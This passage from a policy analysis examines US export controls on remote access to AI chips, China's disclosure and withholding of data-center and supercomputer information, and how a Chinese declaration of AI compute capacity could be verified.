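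The bureau then extended its controls to renting. BIS (2026) announced an interim rule on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes it as an attempt to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers. A supplier now needs a license for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 working in 8-bit arithmetic:

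1,979 × 8 = about 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

Those chips would need only about 1 MW, so the rule should cover almost any data center that Chinese companies use for serious training. The rule adds together data centers that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the work among several buildings. The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

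Data centers that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that want to buy more Nvidia chips, but weaker for those that already have all they need. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier deals could be challenged.

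Washington could learn more about remote compute from the rule, even where the rule doesn't reduce it, though the public may learn much less. Operators applying for licenses will presumably have to identify their Chinese customers and the computing they provide. Nvidia has also begun to limit rentals. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia's overseas partners face a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers.

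The forecast of 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027 predates both the rule and the report of Nvidia's quota, so it may now be too high. Much depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rule. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Rhodium Group considers both robust enforcement of chip controls and a policy of trading them away in deals with Beijing, and expects something in between.

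## What Beijing discloses, withholds and could declare

Outsiders know as much as they do about Chinese data centers partly because many people in China have reasons to advertise them. A large campus brings a city construction work and tax revenue, and gives local officials an achievement to show their superiors, so officials compete publicly for investors. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot's computing capacity passed 125 EFLOPS during the five-year plan that ended in 2025, and that the city government now aims to make Hohhot the world's "computing valley". It sets aside 128 million yuan a year for the industry, including 50 million yuan in computing vouchers, and has set up a 3 billion yuan investment fund.

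Cities outside the hubs also advertise. Zhang and Xu (2026) describe computing subsidies, electricity subsidies and a 2 billion yuan fund in Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, which has no hub. A large site outside the hubs may therefore be easier to notice than the hub map suggests, at least if the city government wanted it there.

The central government publishes totals because it has set itself targets and has to show progress. CGTN (2026) reports that China had 1,880 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of March 2026, more than 80 percent of it in the eight hubs. CGTN labels the total as 16-bit, which removes most of the doubt about the numerical precision used in the official series. The March figure is also consistent with the totals for December (1,590) and June (2,185), as it implies growth of about 300 EFLOPS in each quarter.

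Analysts can test some of these public claims. People's Daily reports that Qingyang had more than 110 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 and planned 22 new data center buildings for 2026. If nearly all of that is intelligent computing, it equals about 111,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus. At Horinger's ratio of 480 H100e per megawatt, Qingyang should have about 230 MW of IT power, and satellite images would show the cooling equipment for that load.

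Officials are less open about chips. Outsiders learned of the rule against foreign chips in state-funded data centers from two anonymous sources, and Huawei doesn't publish its AI chip sales. A city can attract customers by publishing its total capacity, but naming its chips could help Washington cut off the supply. China's supercomputers are the best precedent for what happens when that risk starts to outweigh the benefits of publicity.

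### How the supercomputers went quiet

The TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Operators enter voluntarily by running the Linpack benchmark, which measures how fast a machine solves a very large system of equations, and submitting the result. Chinese machines led the list from 2013 to 2017, while the United States was adding their builders to its Entity List of organizations that need a license to receive American technology.

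| Date | US restrictions | Chinese machines on the TOP500 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology | Tianhe-2A leads |
| 2016–17 | | Sunway TaihuLight leads |
| June 2019 | Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute and three chip companies | |
| April 2021 | Seven more, including four national supercomputing centers | No entry from China's new exascale machines |
| March 2023 | Inspur, a server maker | 134 systems in June |
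| November 2024 | | 62 systems |
| June 2026 | | LineShine enters in first place |
| November 2026 | | 18 systems; LineShine still first |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) identified Sugon, the Wuxi institute and the defense university as the leaders of China's effort to build exascale computers, which can do a billion billion calculations per second. Part of its evidence for sanctioning Sugon was that the company had "publicly acknowledged" military uses of its machines. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) covered the national centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, along with three chip designers.

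Sources disagree by up to six years about when China stopped submitting results. The date given is 2017 in insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025), 2019 in Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026), around 2021 in Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, and 2023 in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026).

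These dates probably refer to different stages. Before LineShine, a Chinese machine last led the list in 2017. After the American supercomputer Frontier took first place in 2022, China still had more systems on the list than any other country, but its newest machines were missing (Chik, *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*). The number of ordinary Chinese systems fell later, from 134 in June 2023 to 62 in November 2024 (Hsiao, *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions*) and 18 by November 2026 (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026).

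A country that submits no new machines gradually drops off the TOP500 without anyone deleting its entries, because the speed needed for 500th place keeps rising. That speed rose 7.3 percent in the latest six months, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

### Whether sanctions were the cause

The most direct evidence is an interview in the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, in which a Chinese scientist involved in the work said that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions with the United States. The scientist was anonymous, but Tom's Hardware similarly reports that Chinese researchers told Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500, that they weren't permitted to submit. In an interview described in Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power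 may exceed all countries*, Dongarra speculated that the motive was concern that having the world's fastest computer might provoke further American restrictions.

But China still entered some machines after sanctions. It entered Sunway TaihuLight in 2016, the year after the United States blacklisted the defense university. In 2026 it entered LineShine from the Shenzhen center, which had been blacklisted in 2021, and American controls on computing had become much tighter since then. The fall in Chinese commercial entries could also partly reflect a lack of interest, since Reuters points out that most big American cloud companies don't submit their systems either.

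Chinese officials may hide a supercomputer when publicity could cut off their access to parts they still need, and publicize it when it shows they can do without those parts. TaihuLight and LineShine both use Chinese processors. Addison Snell, a supercomputing analyst, told Reuters that China's decision to submit LineShine and seek recognition for it was more surprising than the machine's speed. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thought China wanted to persuade the world that export controls were useless.

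Even this version doesn't explain everything, because Sunway OceanLight, one of the machines China never submitted, also used a Chinese processor. A Chinese-designed chip can still depend on foreign factories or tools, and the LineShine disclosures omit the details that would show whether this one does. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes the machine's power, cabinets, network and memory in detail but notes that the exact processor model, its manufacturer and the fabrication process "are not stated". According to Tom's Hardware, Jon Peddie Research attributes the chip to Huawei.

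### What outsiders learned anyway

During the quiet years, foreign experts could work out the general design and capability of the missing machines from scientific papers, which Chinese researchers still published because they wanted credit for their results. Dongarra told Ling that the machines had been running for a while and that their scientists seemed proud of them. Outsiders didn't have comparable measurements of the machines' speed.

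China also kept its own list of its top 100 supercomputers, but insideHPC found it a poor substitute. The top entry, with a peak of 620 petaflops, was identified only by a description of its processors. The list omitted the exascale machines that experts believed China had, so a foreign reader who trusted it would have underestimated the country's fastest computer by at least a third.

LineShine's entry was much more informative, and readers can check its figures against each other. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives 13.79 million cores in processors of 304 cores each, or 45,360 processors. Dongarra gives a peak of 60.3 trillion 64-bit calculations per second and a power draw of 690 watts for each processor:

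45,360 × 60.3 trillion = 2.735 EFLOPS

45,360 × 690 watts = 31.3 MW

TOP500 lists a peak of 2.736 EFLOPS and power of 42.2 MW, which leaves about 11 MW for memory, the network and everything else. Tom's Hardware reports 20,480 two-processor nodes, which is too few for the published number of cores. That figure may come from a test that used only part of the machine.

China revealed little about its AI capacity by publishing details of LineShine. The machine's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 11 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 11,000 H100s, or 0.5 percent of the official national total for June 2026. Its cabinets occupy only about 333 square meters, so an analyst who measured the building's floor area would have learned almost nothing about the machine inside.

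A second new Chinese entry joined the list in November 2026, with more detail about its chips. ServerNews reports that China Telecom's cloud business named both the Hygon processors and the MetaX AI accelerators in the machine. Hygon's chips had last appeared on the list in 2018, the year before the United States blacklisted Hygon and other chip companies. Two entries are a small sample, but they suggest that Chinese operators have become more willing to disclose machines built with Chinese chips.

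Beijing would find it harder to impose an information blackout on AI data centers than on supercomputers. A few national institutes built the top supercomputers and could stop submitting them for ranking without losing customers. Data centers involve hundreds of companies and local governments, many of which need to attract tenants or investors. But Beijing could easily stop publishing the national total, and companies can advertise their buildings without disclosing which chips are inside.

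### Limits on records and maps

Chinese law gives officials other ways to restrict information. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law extended it beyond state secrets to other documents and data that bear on national security. A 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law required agencies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. These terms are broad, and an employee who knows how many chips a building holds may well decide it's safer not to tell a foreigner.

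Some Chinese providers of company records also restricted access from abroad in 2023, which makes it harder to trace who owns a data center's operator. Limits on mapping matter less because they don't affect the coordinates of satellite images. Chinese regulations require public maps to use shifted coordinates, which can put a street several hundred meters from its true position. This probably explains the misaligned streets around Zhangjiakou.

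Many project records, including loan filings, tenders and environmental forms, were still public in 2026. Removing one record wouldn't hide a project, because its code and name usually appear in others. Analysts who save copies early can also tell whether someone has changed or removed a page. Without a copy, they can't easily distinguish a deleted record from a broken link or a website that blocks foreign visitors.

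### The state's own inventory

Beijing knows much more about the country's data centers than it publishes. In September 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced that China had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide", according to China Daily. The monitoring has a commercial purpose. He Baohong, chief engineer of CAICT, said that policy had shifted from building data centers to making sure officials and companies can see, schedule and use existing capacity.

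The ministry set out its system in *算力互联互通行动计划*, an action plan for connecting computing resources that dates from May 2025, according to Huanqiu. Under the plan, each resource gets a code that records its owner, sector, location, type and specifications. A national platform assigns the codes and monitors operations, while regional and industry platforms register and measure resources. The plan leaves the exact contents of the code to a later standard, so it's unclear whether "specifications" would include the chip model and the number of chips.

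The 17 nodes that the ministry has approved are regional parts of this system, not individual data centers. According to a March 2026 notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and the city's communications regulator, one national node issues unique codes, which the regional and industry nodes use to match customers with computing. Companies that wanted to run an industry node in Shanghai needed at least 50 million yuan in registered capital and had six days to apply. The ministry reviews the candidates and publishes the names of those it approves.

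The plan covers "public" computing, which apparently means capacity that other organizations can use, so chips that ByteDance or DeepSeek buys for its own models might never get a code. Its targets are to connect the public resources of China's leading computing companies by the end of 2026 and nearly all public resources by 2028.

The National Data Administration is also building a monitoring platform. People's Daily visited a test version at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, where a screen shows the distribution of computing across the country in real time. Deng Qing, who works on the network there, said such monitoring provides data on workload and utilization. Foreign analysts can only guess at both from moving fans and melted snow. It is unclear how this platform relates to the ministry's system.

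The test platform covered all ten clusters and some places outside the hubs. By the end of March, it had connected 1,370 EFLOPS, about 72 percent of the national total. The unconnected 510 EFLOPS equal about 515,000 H100e, more than six times Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. At least 134 EFLOPS of this must be in the hubs, because they had more than 80 percent of the national total, or over 1,504 EFLOPS. Officials presumably learn about unconnected capacity from reports by companies and local governments. The ministry's September announcement may mean that coverage has improved since March, but China Daily gives no percentage.

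Customers can see a small part of the inventory. Businesses can browse the marketplace on the national service platform, which has accumulated billions of monitoring records, according to China Daily. The action plan also calls for interfaces that let users look up a resource's status. A foreign company renting computing through the marketplace might learn what is for sale, but the plan does not offer outsiders the operating data.

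Energy inspectors also hold records on data centers. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) orders checks on computing facilities with 800 standard racks or more and refers to annexes that name the companies. At 2.5 to 6 kW per rack, the threshold is only 2 to 4.8 MW. The notice carries out a national order, so other provinces are probably inspecting similar sites. These records could cover hundreds of data centers too small for Epoch AI's directory.

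### What a declaration could contain

If Beijing wanted to reassure a foreign government, it could draw on these inventories to declare its data centers. A useful declaration would give each site's address, owner, main tenant, IT power, annual electricity use and number of chips by model. The codes in the ministry's plan already include some of this, and energy authorities have much of the rest. An outsider could check most of the entries.

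| Declared item | Outside check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Address and owner | Satellite images, environmental forms | The owner of the building may not own the chips |
| IT power | Cooling equipment | Estimates are typically within a factor of 1.4 |
| Annual electricity use | City and provincial electricity totals, thermal images | Ordinary servers use power too |
| Chips by model | Chip sales and production, physical inspection | Estimates of Huawei's output have differed fourfold |
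| National total | Sum of the sites, outside chip counts | The same officials may compile both the list and the total |

The electricity figure would be especially useful because foreign governments could compare it with both the building's declared power capacity and the declared number of chips. Suppose Beijing declared 170 MW of IT power at Horinger. At full load and a PUE of 1.2, the campus would use about 1.8 billion kWh a year. If the declaration listed only 50,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, which need about 80 MW, but the campus used 1.7 billion kWh, a foreign government would have good reason to ask what else was running. If it listed 105,000 chips but the campus used 0.6 billion kWh, many of the chips would be idle or missing.

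Inspections would be a stronger check on the declared sites. If a tenth of the entries were false, inspectors who visited 20 sites at random would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. But visiting the declared sites, even all of them, would not reveal any that Beijing had left out.

To test for omissions, a foreign government would have to compare the declaration with sites it had found itself. Suppose it had found 30 and the declaration included them all. If the declaration omitted a tenth of such sites, the chance of that result would be only 4 percent. The test works only if the foreign government keeps its own list secret until Beijing has handed over the declaration, since otherwise officials could include the sites it already knew about. It would also reveal little about deliberately hidden sites.

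Checking a Chinese declaration against chip sales would reveal only large omissions, because outside estimates of China's chip total are too uncertain to show that a few campuses are missing. The check would work better for chips whose makers publish their sales, such as the H200s that Nvidia sold to China in 2026.

### Why Beijing might refuse

The main argument for a declaration is that it would take Beijing little extra work. Chinese officials have already told companies to register their resources, set up platforms to monitor them and sent inspectors to check their energy use. A declaration would need no new sensors and no foreign equipment inside the data centers. It could also help China if American officials were overestimating its computing and tightening controls in response.

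This argument is weaker than it sounds, because no single Chinese authority seems to have a complete and reliable list. The data administration's platform lacked more than a quarter of the national total in March, and the ministry's codes are for public computing. Some owners also have reasons to mislead the government. A company with smuggled Nvidia chips would be unlikely to enter their model and location in a national register, so even an honest declaration by Beijing could be wrong about the chips that worry Washington most.

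A declaration from Beijing could also leave sites out. A Chinese organization's ranking of the country's supercomputers looked official but omitted the most powerful machines. An authority that can see every site could choose which ones to remove, and it would know better than anyone how to make the remaining figures agree. It couldn't easily change what satellites see, so it could most effectively hide small sites and the chips inside large ones.

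The greatest danger for Beijing is probably that Washington would use the declaration for sanctions. The 2019 rule added four addresses for the defense university, which had been buying equipment under another name at addresses not on the blacklist. A full declaration would give American officials the addresses, owners and tenants of sites across the country. When Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, announced the 2021 restrictions, she said her department would use "the full extent of its authorities" to keep American technology from supporting China's military modernization. Military planners could also use a list of coordinates and power supplies to choose targets, although the largest campuses are already easy to find.

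The ministry's action plan calls for international cooperation on computing, but only to promote China's approach to connecting computing resources. Any exchange of declarations would also require the United States to offer information. American cloud companies haven't disclosed how much of their computing serves Chinese customers, so Washington would have to collect that information before it could offer it.

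The two governments could begin with less sensitive figures, each declaring the number of AI chips by model and by province or state, without addresses or owners. Such a list would be much less useful for sanctions or targeting, but foreign analysts could still compare it with chip sales, regional electricity use and the campuses they have already measured. It would also separate Huawei's chips from Nvidia's, which the current EFLOPS totals do not. However, Beijing would have to reveal roughly how many chips Huawei makes, and the LineShine disclosures suggest that it most wants to protect the supply of chips.
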